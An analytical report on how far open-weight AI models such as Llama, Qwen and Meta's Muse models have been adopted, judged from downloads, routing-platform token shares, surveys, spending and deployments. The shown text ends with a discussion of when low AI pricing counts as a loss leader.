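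The date Qwen took the lead is uncertain. Lambert and Brand put it as early as June 2024, but they attribute that month's unusual figures mostly to spam that got past their filter. They also say Llama had its largest lead in the second half of 2024, after the release of Llama 3.1. Llama peaked in August 2024, and from May 2025 Qwen consistently had at least 40 percent, so Qwen's lasting lead must have begun between those dates.

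Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) cites Hugging Face's own, larger count of more than 151,000 models derived from Qwen. That count includes compressed copies, which take little work to make. Constellation Research argues that building on a model is a deeper commitment than downloading it. This is true on average, but a model made for a student's homework adds as much to the count as one that answers a bank's customers.

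Many of the most valuable derived models don't appear in these counts because their owners keep them private. Fireworks, which hosts models, told Constellation Research that more than 95 percent of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' own data. A company that has paid for such a model has little reason to publish it.

Scientific papers offer a similar measure. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) separates papers that use a single family of models from those that compare several. The separation matters because researchers depend on a model when they build a whole study on it, rather than just trying it in a comparison. In the single-family papers, Qwen accounted for 49.9 percent of open-model choices and Chinese families together for 60.5 percent, leaving 39.5 percent for Llama and all other open models. However, researchers often need to inspect or modify a model's weights,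 so their choices are weak evidence of what a business would buy.

### Token share on routing platforms

Routing platforms such as OpenRouter, which pass each request to one of many models, record how many tokens each model processes. These figures measure use, which download counts don't. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter's traffic. Most of its authors work for OpenRouter and the others for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They had records of which model handled each request and how long the request was, but not the text.

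Between November 2024 and November 2025, Llama models processed 3.96 trillion tokens. This put Meta third among developers of open models, behind DeepSeek with 14.37 trillion and Qwen with 5.59 trillion. Llama accounted for about 12 percent of the total for the ten largest open developers.

These figures include a lot of non-business use. OpenRouter sorted a small sample of requests by topic, using customers who had agreed to this in return for a discount. Roleplay, such as conversations with fictional characters, made up about 52 percent of the tokens that open models processed, and programming made up 15 to 20 percent. Roleplay's share was about a third for Chinese open models, so it must have been above 52 percent for the remaining open models as a group, which includes Llama. People who pay for roleplay every week have adopted the model, but their use doesn't show that companies trust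 it with their work.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. They have chosen a service whose main attraction is easy switching between models, whereas a large company is more likely to have a contract with one or two suppliers. Some are only testing models. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) reports that visitors to OpenRouter's own chat page used 13.4 billion tokens in one week of April 2025. Companies that run models on their own machines don't appear in OpenRouter's data. As Aubakirova and colleagues point out, this omission particularly affects small models, which are the easiest to run privately and the most downloaded part of the Llama family.

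Lambert and Brand, who also obtained data from OpenRouter, report that Llama's share of open-model tokens fell from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by August. OpenRouter gave them data on only the ten most-used open models each month, so "zero" means that no Llama model was in the top ten. Use spread across several older Llama models would be missing from the data if none of them made the top ten.

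Headline figures for open models as a group can leave out Llama. Vercel, an American company that hosts websites and software, runs a routing platform called AI Gateway. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) gives open models 36 percent of the platform's tokens in July 2026, up from 11 percent in April. That share counts only four Chinese developers that serve their own models, so customers who switched from those models to Llama would lower it.

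Constellation Research cites Vercel data in which open models had 62 percent of tokens on 22 August and about half over the preceding two months. That is hard to reconcile with 36 percent for July unless Vercel used a broader definition for those figures. On OpenRouter, open models' share was about a third in late 2025, and Tunguz, in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, reports 69.1 percent in a 2026 snapshot. Open models have clearly gained a lot of traffic in 2026, most of it going to Chinese models, but their exact share depends on who measures it and how.

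The most informative figures from OpenRouter are for retention, the proportion of users who come back. Aubakirova and colleagues grouped users by the month they started using a model and followed each group. Of those who began with Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, about 40 percent were still using it in the fifth month. Many people tried Llama 4 Maverick, but retention was poor in every group, including the earliest. Retention comes closest to measuring adoption as repeated use, though these figures cover only people who can switch models easily.

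### Surveys and spending records

Surveys can reach companies that run models privately. The most widely quoted come from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic and OpenRouter. Anthropic competes with Meta, so Menlo benefits if customers believe companies prefer closed models. Menlo discloses these investments in its reports.

In the summer of 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and large companies. The respondents reported that open models handled 13 percent of their AI workloads, down from 19 percent in Menlo's previous survey. Llama had 9 percent, or more than two thirds of open-model use. Anthropic had 32 percent, OpenAI 25 and Google 20.

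In November Menlo surveyed 495 decision-makers at American companies. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) put open models' share at 11 percent and partly blamed Llama, because Meta had released no major model since April. They still found that Llama was the most widely adopted open model in large companies. Chinese models had only 1 percent, though they were far ahead of Llama on OpenRouter at the time.

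The fall from 13 to 11 percent may not be real. The summer figure is a share of workloads, while the November figure is an estimated share of spending. Open models are cheaper, so their share of spending would be lower than their share of workloads even if companies' usage had not changed. The samples also differ, and with 150 respondents, chance alone could move a 13 percent share by up to about five points either way, or more once Menlo weights the answers by company size. There is strong evidence that companies preferred closed models in 2025, but only weak evidence that open models' share declined during the year.

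Spending records don't rely on respondents' guesses or memories. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, can see what its customers buy. According to Fortune (2026), 6.1 percent of Ramp's AI-buying customers paid for a model-serving platform in July 2026, up from 4.5 percent in January. Companies use these platforms mostly to rent open models. The records don't show which models a company used, and they leave out companies that run open models themselves or rent them as part of a larger cloud bill.

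Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026) gives a somewhat higher figure, with about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers running an open model in production in June 2026. This counts all open models, regardless of who served them. The higher figure isn't surprising, since Vercel's customers are mostly companies that build software.

### Named deployments

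A deployment is the use of a model in a working product or process. Meta named Spotify and the start-up Fynopsis among Llama's users, and McKay added AT&T and DoorDash in *Meta’s Llama AI Model Hits 1 Billion Downloads*. A company's name alone shows little about the scale of use, because the company may run Llama in a product with millions of users or in one team's experiment.

Spotify used Llama to write commentary for its AI disc jockey and short explanations of why a listener might enjoy a recommended song or podcast. Its engineers fine-tuned the model on examples of good writing from its editors. Open weights suited this work because Spotify could train the model in its own style. The texts were also short enough for a small model to write, which matters because Spotify needs them for a very large number of listeners.

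AT&T fine-tuned Llama for customer service, where it helped answer search questions and identify common problems in customers' conversations. Meta has presented lower cost and faster answers as the main benefits. At DoorDash, software engineers used Llama to answer questions from internal documents and review code changes. Companies often prefer to keep such material on machines they control, though many suppliers of closed models promise not to train on it.

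These accounts date from 2024 and come from Meta and its customers, who had an interest in good publicity. They show that large companies found practical uses for Llama, but not how much they used it or whether they still do.

Companies rarely announce failed deployments. One respondent to Menlo's summer survey had tested Llama and DeepSeek in early prototypes, but ran everything in production on closed models because the open ones "couldn't keep up with the performance of closed-source over time". These tests would have added to Llama's download count, and perhaps put the company on a list of users, even though it didn't adopt Llama.

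### Revenue and the small share of cheap models

Revenue is usually strong evidence of adoption because customers rarely keep paying for something they don't use. But it is a poor measure of adoption for open models because low revenue can mean either that nobody wants a model or that many people run it for free.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared use and revenue on OpenRouter, which by their estimate handles just under 1 percent of the market. Closed models had on average 80 percent of tokens and more than 95 percent of revenue. Open models cost about 84 percent less per token, or 87 percent less according to a summary by MIT Sloan. With 20 percent of the tokens at 16 percent of the closed models' price, open models would bring in about 4 percent of the revenue, which is consistent with the reported shares.

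The open models scored about 90 percent as high as the best closed models on benchmarks when they came out, and usually caught up within three to six months. Nagle and Yue were puzzled that customers kept using closed models even when an open one was both cheaper and better on the benchmarks.

To measure this, they looked for closed models with a cheaper open alternative that scored higher. Suppose a closed model costs $5 per million tokens and scores 70, while an open one costs $1 and scores 75. They calculated what customers would save by switching in every such case. On OpenRouter, the saving was $104 million to $146 million for 2025, or 57 to 80 percent of the platform's revenue. They then extended the result to the whole market, which gave a preferred estimate of $24.8 billion.

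The larger figure is based on the assumptions that the other 99 percent of the market resembles OpenRouter and that benchmark scores fully measure quality. Nagle and Yue acknowledge that factors they couldn't measure may also affect customers' choices. They suggest switching costs, brand trust and reluctance to use foreign models, but their data can't separate these explanations.

On OpenRouter, quality that benchmarks miss is probably a better explanation than the difficulty of switching. Changing the model there takes almost no programming, and although a customer still has to check that the new model works, that is also true of a new closed model. If a mistake in a program takes an engineer an hour to fix, saving a few cents on tokens isn't worth a slightly higher chance of error. Menlo's respondents said they chose models mainly for performance. In Vercel's data for June 2026, Anthropic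 took at least 72 percent of spending on coding agents, back-office agents and the automatic building of apps, where mistakes are expensive.

Aubakirova and colleagues also found little connection between price and use across the models on OpenRouter. Models priced 10 percent lower had only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. They compared different models at their existing prices, and a cheap model may have few users because it is weak, so the result doesn't show what would happen if one developer cut its price.

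Part of Nagle and Yue's finding is now out of date, because open models handle far more than 20 percent of tokens on both OpenRouter and Vercel's platform. The gap in revenue has narrowed much less. In July 2026 the four Chinese developers that Vercel counts had 36 percent of tokens but only 8.6 percent of spending, more than double their June share. Vercel calculates spending from list prices, so the figures don't reflect private discounts. Customers use open models for a great deal of routine work because of their low prices, but still spend most of their money on closed ones.

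### What happened after Llama 4

People often date Llama's decline from the release of Llama 4 in April 2025, but two of the measures had already peaked by then.

| Measure of Llama's adoption | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new derived models | 44% in August 2024 (peak) | 11% in February 2026 |
| Token share among leading open models on OpenRouter | 37.4% in January 2025 (peak) | Outside the top ten by August 2025 |
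| Share of companies' AI workloads | 9% in mid-2025 | Not published; still the leading open model in November 2025 |
| Total downloads on Hugging Face | 323.7 million in September 2025 | 476.0 million in March 2026 |

Llama's share of derived models began to fall eight months before Llama 4, around the time Alibaba released Qwen 2.5. Llama's token share peaked in January 2025, just as DeepSeek was releasing V3 and R1. Better competitors started the decline, and Llama 4 did not reverse it. A strong Llama 4 might have reversed it, since Llama 3.1 had given Meta its largest lead a year earlier.

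Llama's use fell faster where users could switch models more easily. On OpenRouter, Llama went from more than a third of open-model tokens to outside the top ten in seven months. Such turnover is normal on routing platforms. In July 2026, 81 percent of the tokens on Vercel's platform went to models that hadn't been available there six months earlier. Companies moved more slowly. Only 11 percent of the respondents to Menlo's summer survey had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier.

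Companies' loyalty to a model supplier helps that supplier only if it keeps releasing better models. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta's turn to closed models worried developers who had built projects on Llama. They could keep using the models they had, but they had to look elsewhere for better ones. The old Llama models therefore stayed in use long after Llama's share of new projects had fallen.

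Developers had not necessarily turned against American open models. GPT-OSS, which OpenAI released a few months after Llama 4, was far more popular than most models of its size. Lambert has repeatedly found that Western open models are used much more than Chinese ones of equal size and ability, which gives Muse Spark Open a better chance of being adopted than its benchmark scores alone suggest.

### Which measures prove the most

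For an open model, a low figure on any of these measures is weak evidence, because private use may be large. High figures differ in how much they prove about adoption. From strongest to weakest, the measures are:

1. Revenue from customers who keep paying the normal price. They need the model enough to spend money on it again and again.
2. Tokens used by returning customers. These show repeated use, though not whether the work is valuable. Token share without retention is weaker, because a new model can gain it from people who are only trying it.
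3. Named deployments, if the company explains what the model does and still uses it. They prove adoption by that company and no other.
4. Surveys of buyers. They cover private use, but depend on the sample, the question and the honesty of the answers.
5. Derived models. Somebody did some work with the model, perhaps only once.
6. Downloads. A computer requested the files.

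## Practical use of the Muse models

By December 2026, the Muse models had test results good enough for many coding and office tasks, but there was little public evidence that outside developers and businesses had adopted them. No Muse model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter in late October. Meta's best-known usage figure, 10 million, is for its consumer agent, also called Muse, and the people using that agent chose an app rather than a model.

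### How good the models are

Meta released Muse Spark Open with a table of benchmark results comparing it with other open models. Riley (2026) reports three of the tests in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*.

| Test | Muse Spark Open | Other open models |
|---|---|---|
| JobBench (agent tasks) | 61.8 | Inkling 31.1, Nemotron 3 Ultra 27.2 (both American) |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (coding) | 76.4 | Kimi K3 85; GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 also higher (all Chinese) |
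| MCP-Atlas (using other software) | 89.2 | Every model in Meta's table lower |

Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Muse Spark Open fails about 24 percent of the tasks and Kimi K3 fails 15 percent. A programmer whose own tasks resemble those in the test would have to step in about one and a half times as often with Meta's model as with Kimi K3.

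MCP-Atlas is named after the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. It gives the model a task in plain language without naming the tools needed, so the model has to work out which of 220 tools to use and in what order.

Meta chose which tests to include, so an independent ranking is better evidence. Using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Lambert places Muse Spark Open above GLM-5.2, near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He considers it easily the strongest American open model. Without it and Beam, which the American start-up Reflection announced the same week, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been ahead of the best Western one.

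Artificial Analysis index scores from different months may not be comparable. In October Lambert described Muse Spark Open as smarter than Mistral Large 4, which scored 38. In November TrustList gave the newer Muse Spark 1.3 a score of only 37. Either the index changed in between or one of these figures is wrong.

Some observers suspected that Meta's extra safety training had damaged the open model, because the model came out after Muse Spark 1.3 but was weaker. Lambert thinks Meta started from version 1.2, in which case the safety training lowered its score by only about one point on the index. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used framework for training models, confirms the version in the title of *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026).

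### Coding agents

Meta designed Muse Spark Open mainly for coding and other agent work. According to Riley, its training drew on what Meta calls "real developer workflows", including long debugging sessions and changes that affect many files. Meta tested the model in Muse Code by having it fix bugs and add features in Ice Cubes, an open-source iPhone app for the social network Mastodon. The changes were to a real program, but Meta chose the program and the examples.

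OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) attributes 79 percent of the routing platform's tokens in November to agents, up from 19 percent in December 2025. The average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens. Muse Spark Open can take in up to a million tokens at once, more than ten times that amount.

Developers can use a Muse model in Meta's Muse Code, or connect a different coding tool to Meta's API or to a host. Meta doesn't appear to have published the number of Muse Code users. OpenRouter's rankings cover part of the use through other tools and give an upper limit for that part.

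No Muse model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter in one week of late October. The tenth processed 5.19 trillion tokens, or roughly 3 percent of the platform's traffic, so every Muse model must have processed less. OpenRouter also ranks developers by their share of requests. For the week beginning 19 October, it named nine developers, the smallest of which had 1.8 percent. Meta wasn't among them, so its share was below that, even with the old Llama models included.

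These limits apply only to OpenRouter. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026), the platform's data leave out developers' own APIs, cloud platforms and private machines. Muse Code subscribers send every request straight to Meta, so even heavy use wouldn't affect the rankings.

### Lambert's case for wide adoption

Lambert gave several reasons to expect more. He argued that Western open models get far more use than Chinese ones of the same size and ability, even though the Chinese ones usually come out first. Muse Spark Open also arrived just after open models had become good enough to run agents. Hosts were expanding quickly, and many companies wanted a model they could control. In such a market, even an adequate model could do well.

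OpenRouter showed no sign of this by late November. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is a useful comparison because Lambert rates it about as highly as Muse Spark Open. The identifier of its updated version, V4.1 Flash 1017, is dated 17 October, two days after Meta's release. Before the end of the month it was the most used model on OpenRouter, with 35.4 trillion tokens in a week, almost seven times the most that any Muse model could have had.

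The comparison is an imperfect test of Lambert's claim, which is about models of equal size, because developers usually reserve the name "Flash" for smaller, cheaper models. DeepSeek also had many customers who only needed to upgrade from the previous version.

American models as a group didn't gain share either. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) reports that American models processed 18.97 trillion of OpenRouter's 172 trillion tokens in the week before Muse Spark Open came out. In the week to 22 November, the three American models in the top nine processed 19.21 trillion of 210 trillion, according to Yicai Global. The American share therefore fell from 11 to 9 percent, assuming Chu's total also covers only the leading models.

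Muse Spark Open could still have been moderately popular. Models outside the top nine processed about 80 trillion tokens in that November week, and any one of them could have processed several trillion without appearing in the published rankings.

Price is a more likely reason for Meta's low share than reluctance to use open models. Reluctance can't explain it, because open models handled 78 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31 percent a year earlier. Agents on the platform paid an average of $0.12 per million tokens in the week of 9 November, and about 99 percent of their tokens are input. If hosts still charged their launch-day prices for Muse Spark Open, an agent with that mix and 80 percent of its input cached would pay about $0.41 per million tokens, more than three times the average.

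The ranking of Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from the American chip company Nvidia, also suggests that price matters a great deal. Its free version was eighth on OpenRouter in late October, ahead of every Muse model, even though Nemotron scored less than half as much as Muse Spark Open on JobBench.

Lambert thought that if anything held Muse Spark Open back, it would be the licence. He considers complex, non-standard terms an unnecessary risk for a developer trying to regain users. OpenRouter's figures are a poor test of this argument because they leave out much of the use by large companies that put the model in their products. Those companies have reason to worry about the licence's revenue threshold, while a programmer who rents the model for a small project has little.

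The licence may also be milder than Lambert believes. Riley reports that only hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue need a separate agreement, and that developers who put the model in their own software pay nothing. If so, a bank or supermarket chain would face no revenue limit, but many hosts would. A host that has to share revenue with Meta has less room to cut its price, so the licence could be reducing use indirectly.

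Five weeks of rankings are not enough to show how widely Muse Spark Open will be adopted. Lambert and Brand's relative adoption score for GPT-OSS covered that model's first 180 days, and Muse Spark Open won't have been out that long until mid-April 2027.

### Business agents and customer service

A business agent answers customers or does office work for a company. To refund a late order, for example, it has to find the order, check the refund rules and instruct the payment system. Muse Spark Open's MCP-Atlas score suggests that it is good at choosing tools for such a job, although it failed about one in nine of the test's tasks. The test doesn't measure whether the model would keep to the refund rules when a customer argues with it.

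Meta only recently began building a business around large corporate customers. It announced the Meta Enterprise Platform on 28 September and hired Chirantan "CJ" Desai to run it (Meta, 2026). Large companies often spend months testing a supplier and agreeing a contract, so few of the platform's customers could have had a Muse model in production by December.

Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that Shopify and Walmart are helping Meta develop the Personal Agent Protocol, a standard for how consumers' agents deal with those of businesses. This doesn't necessarily mean that either company uses a Muse model. Walmart, for example, could presumably follow the standard with any model. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, expects uneven adoption of the protocol because some businesses don't want to give up their direct relationship with customers.

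The API also has drawbacks for large buyers. Meta launched it only for developers in the United States, doesn't sell Muse Wonder Full through it and stores customers' content even on the standard tier. A company that needs its content deleted immediately would have to use a host with stricter terms or its own machines.

### Running the models privately

Memory is the main obstacle to running Muse Spark Open privately. Storing each parameter less precisely reduces the memory needed but can make the model's answers worse.

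| Bytes per parameter | Muse Spark Open | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (uncompressed) | 1,632 GB | 60 GB |
| 1 | 816 GB | 30 GB |
| 0.5 | 408 GB | 15 GB |

*These figures cover the parameters alone. The model needs further memory for the text it is working on.*

A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of chip memory. One such server can hold the one-byte version of Muse Spark Open, but the uncompressed version needs two. Meta also distributes the weights through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so a company can rent servers instead of buying them and run the model in its own cloud account. This is probably the easiest option for a business that already keeps its data with one of those providers.

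The smallest desktop set-up that Meta describes is two linked Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each, which can hold the one-byte version with about 200 gigabytes to spare. Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF* is a more compressed version for llama.cpp, a program that runs models on ordinary computers. At exactly half a byte per parameter, the model would fit on one Mac Studio, but compressed formats usually store some parameters more precisely, so a single machine would have little or no memory left for long documents.

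The two Macs can generate somewhat under 30 tokens a second if they take turns. At that speed, an agent that needs to write 50,000 tokens to fix a difficult bug would take about half an hour, plus the time to read the program and the results of each test. That may be acceptable for a job left running over lunch, but it would frustrate a programmer waiting for the result. *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open AI Optimized for Mac Studio* (Levytam, 2026) covers Apple's own published speed tests for these clusters.

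Meta also ran the model on the two Macs to edit video. The model reviewed footage frame by frame in the editing program DaVinci Resolve, picked the strongest moments and cropped them for vertical screens. Running the model on one's own machines makes sense here because video files are large and may be confidential. A pair of desktops best suits one person or a small team, since every additional user competes for the same machines.

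*What Muse Spark Open's 816B size means for developers* (Owen, 2026) recommends Muse Glimmer for laptops instead. Glimmer is dense, so the laptop must read all of its parameters to generate each token. Even with parameters stored at half a byte each, a laptop with 150 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth could generate at most ten tokens a second. This is fast enough to summarise a confidential letter, but slow for an agent that writes thousands of tokens.

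Some organisations with strong reasons to keep a model on site can't use Muse Spark Open. According to Riley, Meta forbids its use for military purposes and critical infrastructure, which would prevent an operator from using it to help run a power grid. Glimmer's Apache licence has no such restriction.

Nobody has a count of private installations. Meta named no users when it announced Muse Spark Open, and asked developers to use Hugging Face's forums to describe what they build. Download figures wouldn't provide a reliable count, since Hugging Face's figures are skewed towards small models such as Glimmer and would exclude copies obtained through the cloud services.

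### Further training on a company's own data

A company can adapt either open Muse model to its own work. According to PyTorch, TorchTitan, its software for training large models, supports two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good answers, such as replies written by a company's best support staff. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and training makes the behavior that led to success more likely. A software company could count an attempt as successful if the program passes its tests after the model changes it.

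Adjusting all of Muse Spark Open's parameters takes far more memory than running the model. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter. Two hold the parameter and two hold its gradient, which gives the direction of the next adjustment. The other 12 hold a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages of past gradients. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, so it needs about 13 terabytes, which takes at least 12 servers with eight H200 chips each. Muse Glimmer needs about 480 gigabytes, which fits on one server.

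Most companies would therefore leave the original parameters of Muse Spark Open unchanged and train a small set of added ones. This takes little more memory than running the model. It works well for teaching a model a style or a narrow task, but less well for teaching it a lot of new knowledge.

Further training is one of the best reasons to choose an open Muse model over Meta's API, because the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Wonder aren't available for customers to retrain. The drawback is that customers have to start from an older and weaker model. Lambert sees a growing market in this kind of work, and Fireworks says that almost all its traffic goes to specialised models, which supports his view. Neither source shows how much of the work uses Muse, and most of the resulting models stay private.

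### The consumer agent

The consumer agent called Muse has much clearer user figures than any of the models. On 21 October, Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set it up since its launch on 8 September. About a quarter of them, roughly 2.5 million people, used it every day. Сизов (2026) reports in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* that the market research firm Sensor Tower had published a matching estimate earlier that week.

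Internal data from a few weeks after the launch showed fewer active users. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* reports that just over 3 million people gave the agent at least one instruction a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way. These figures are consistent with Zuckerberg's because they are older and leave out people who set up the agent and then stopped using it.

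Shopping is the most common use, with an average purchase of more than $200, according to Osmonbekov. People also connect the agent to their email and calendars. Zuckerberg said the early numbers were more than twice those of Threads, Meta's text-based social network, when it started. Threads had 100 million sign-ups within a week of its launch in 2023, so he was probably comparing something other than sign-ups, such as regular use.

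The agent is free for most people, and Meta can promote it in apps that 3.64 billion people use on an average day (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). The 10 million figure therefore reflects Meta's reach and the appeal of a free assistant. It does not show that any developer compared Muse Spark with its rivals and chose it.

The purchases are some evidence that the underlying model can complete multi-step tasks, since people trust it with their money. Meta's figures don't show how often Muse bought the wrong item or failed to finish an order, which a business considering the model for its own agent would also want to know.

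## What makes a price a loss leader

A loss leader is a product that a company sells below cost because it expects to profit from something else the buyer does afterward. A shop that sells old stock at a loss to clear its shelves doesn't have a loss leader, because it expects nothing more from the buyer. Nor does a shop that draws crowds with cheap milk but still earns a cent on every bottle, since it isn't selling below cost.

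### The theory from retailing

*Retail Pricing and Advertising Strategies* (Lal and Matutes, 1994) models shops that compete for customers who don't know every price in advance. The shops attract customers by advertising some goods at prices below marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. They profit from the other goods those customers planned to buy.

*Loss Leading as an Exploitative Practice* (Chen and Rey, 2011) uses an example to show that loss leaders can also be profitable when customers know every price. Suppose a large shop sells wine, which costs it nothing, and milk, which costs it $4. Customers value the wine at $10 and the milk at $6. Half of them are busy, and each trip to a shop takes time they value at $4. The other half don't mind making several trips. A discount shop sells only milk, for $2.

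If the large shop charges $8 for wine and $4 for milk, busy customers buy both there, while the others buy only the wine and get their milk from the discount shop. The large shop earns $8 from each customer. If it instead charges $2 for milk and $10 for wine, it loses $2 on every unit of milk it sells, but its average profit per customer rises to $9. Busy customers still pay $12 in total, and the others pay $2 more for their wine.

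A third explanation is impulse buying. In research described by the American Economic Association (2017), the economist Johnson argues that big stores sell bread below cost because shoppers know they need bread and will buy other things on a whim once they are inside.

Theory also suggests that loss leaders work only in fairly special circumstances. Ambrus and Weinstein, in *Price Dispersion and Loss Leaders*, assume that each customer buys everything at one shop. They find that loss leading can't last under competition if people buy the same amount whatever the price, or if customers' wants are too varied. A company with one cheap product and one profitable product therefore doesn't necessarily have a loss leader, because something has to connect the two.

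In groceries, a loss leader is connected to profitable products because shoppers buy them together. Chen and Rey expect their argument to hold in other industries if a company has market power in one market, faces tough competition in another, and offers customers some convenience in buying from a single supplier. Meta has market power in advertising and faces tough competition in AI models. But a developer who rents Muse Spark doesn't necessarily buy or see more advertising, so a connection between the two markets needs separate evidence.

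A price below cost may not cause a loss. *Promotional Allowances* (Martimort and Pouyet, 2025) models a shop that sells a product for less than it paid and receives a rebate from the manufacturer on the extra units it sells. Comparing only the retail and wholesale prices would show a loss that the rebate may have covered. The first condition therefore has to count everything the seller receives for a sale, including non-monetary payments and payments from anyone other than the buyer.

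### Which cost the price is below

A grocer's cost for a product is easy to identify. When Britain's competition authority investigated supermarkets in 2000, it found that nearly all the large ones sold a few products for less than they had paid for them, as Chen and Rey recount. Meta doesn't buy finished tokens from a supplier, so it has no comparable purchase price, and whether it sells below cost depends on which costs are counted.

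A hypothetical company sells 100 trillion tokens a year through an API at an average price of $1.00 per million, for revenue of $100 million. It uses the same model in a free chatbot, which handles nine times as many tokens.

| Level of cost | What it adds to the level above | Total per million tokens | Profit or loss at $1.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable cost | $40 million for electricity and for computing time rented by the hour | $0.40 | +$0.60 |
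| Avoidable cost | $30 million for machines and staff the company could give up if it closed the API | $0.70 | +$0.30 |
| Long-run incremental cost | $20 million already spent on building the API and adapting the model to it | $0.90 | +$0.10 |
| Full cost | $40 million, a tenth of the $400 million spent on training the model | $1.30 | −$0.30 |

Variable cost rises with each extra token. Avoidable cost is everything the company would stop paying if it closed the API. Long-run incremental cost covers everything the company spends because the API exists, including money it can't get back. Full cost adds a portion of the costs that several products share, mainly training.

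That last share is largely a matter of choice. The company in the example divided its training bill by tokens, so the API bears a tenth of it. If it divided the bill by revenue, the API would bear all $400 million, because the chatbot earns nothing, and the full cost would be $4.90. If it assumed that it would have trained the model for the chatbot anyway, the API would bear none of the bill, and the cost would be $0.90. Meta faces the same choice with Muse Spark, which *Build with Muse Spark, now available on Meta Model API* (De Paola, Treacy and Walters, 2026) describes as the model behind Meta AI products that serve hundreds of millions of people.

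Full cost also depends on how much the company sells. If API sales doubled and the company still assigned $40 million of training costs to the API, the full cost would fall from $1.30 to $1.00. The company would then break even at the same price, even though serving a token cost no less than before.

Avoidable cost also depends on what else the company could do with its chips. Running chips for API customers costs little more than electricity if they would otherwise stand idle, but if the company could rent them out, the lost rent is also a cost. Hsiao (2026), in *Meta bets on price to crack AI model market*, noted that investors were already asking whether the industry had built more computing power than it could use profitably. A company with spare capacity can profit from a price at which a competitor that had to buy chips would lose money.

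These distinctions change what we conclude about real companies. Anthropic's October prospectus gave an 85 percent margin, according to Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. That margin must leave out most of the company's spending. Sacra, a research firm, puts Anthropic's third-quarter operating margin at minus 3 percent, or 15 percent excluding stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions.

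SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each present their profitability both with and without training costs, and argues that training should count as a cost of what they sell. This makes sense over several years, because a developer that stops training will soon have an outdated model and few customers. But serving one more customer this month doesn't increase the cost of training.

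Avoidable cost is the best threshold for a loss leader, because a company that sells below it would have more money if it dropped the product. It is also the closest equivalent to what a grocer pays for milk, which is nearly all the shop would save by not stocking it. A price below variable cost is always below avoidable cost. A price between avoidable and full cost helps to pay for training, but not enough to sustain a company that sells nothing else.

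### Other reasons for a low price

A company may set a low price and still make a small profit on each sale. *Loss leader or low margin leader?*, a 2012 working paper, examines when shops instead advertise a product below cost. In its model, they do so when competing shops are similar enough. When the shops differ more, the advertised product may be a "low margin leader", which attracts customers and still earns a little. Both kinds of product have low prices and draw many customers, so an outsider can tell them apart only by knowing the cost.

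With introductory pricing, a company sells below today's cost because it expects the same product to become profitable later. If serving a million tokens costs $1.50 now and half as much next year, a company charging $1.00 loses $0.50 now and earns $0.25 next year. Hsiao describes Meta's entry as a bet on where the economics of AI are heading, which fits this strategy. Costs can fall quickly relative to revenue. The Synthesis AI's *The Margin* reports that Anthropic spent 71 cents on computing for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and projected 56 cents for the second.

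Cross-subsidy means paying for one line of business out of the profits of another. Every loss leader needs a source of money to cover the loss, but a company can also cross-subsidise a product without expecting anything back. A postal service that uses profits from city mail to deliver to remote farms doesn't expect the farmers to make up the difference. If Meta used advertising profits to cover losses on the API merely because Zuckerberg wanted to be in the AI business, that would be a cross-subsidy but not a loss leader.

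Some products are cheap because a different group of customers pays. Newspapers charge readers little and advertisers a lot. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, model a platform that brings two such groups together, for example a payment card that links buyers and shops. Its profit is:

Profit = (price to buyers + price to sellers − cost of a transaction) × number of transactions

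Only the sum of the two prices has to exceed the cost. If a transaction costs $1.00, the platform can charge buyers $0.40 and sellers $0.80 and earn $0.20 each time. It makes no sense to say the platform loses $0.60 on buyers, because it can't serve a buyer without serving a seller. Rochet and Tirole use the phrase "loss leader" for the low-priced side of such a market, but warn that people who calculate a separate profit for each side divide the costs arbitrarily. They also distinguish these markets from razors and blades, where the same person buys both and can consider the price of blades before choosing a razor.

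Finally, a customer can give the seller data as well as money. The seller then makes a loss only if the money and the data together are worth less than the cost of supplying the product.

### Five hard cases

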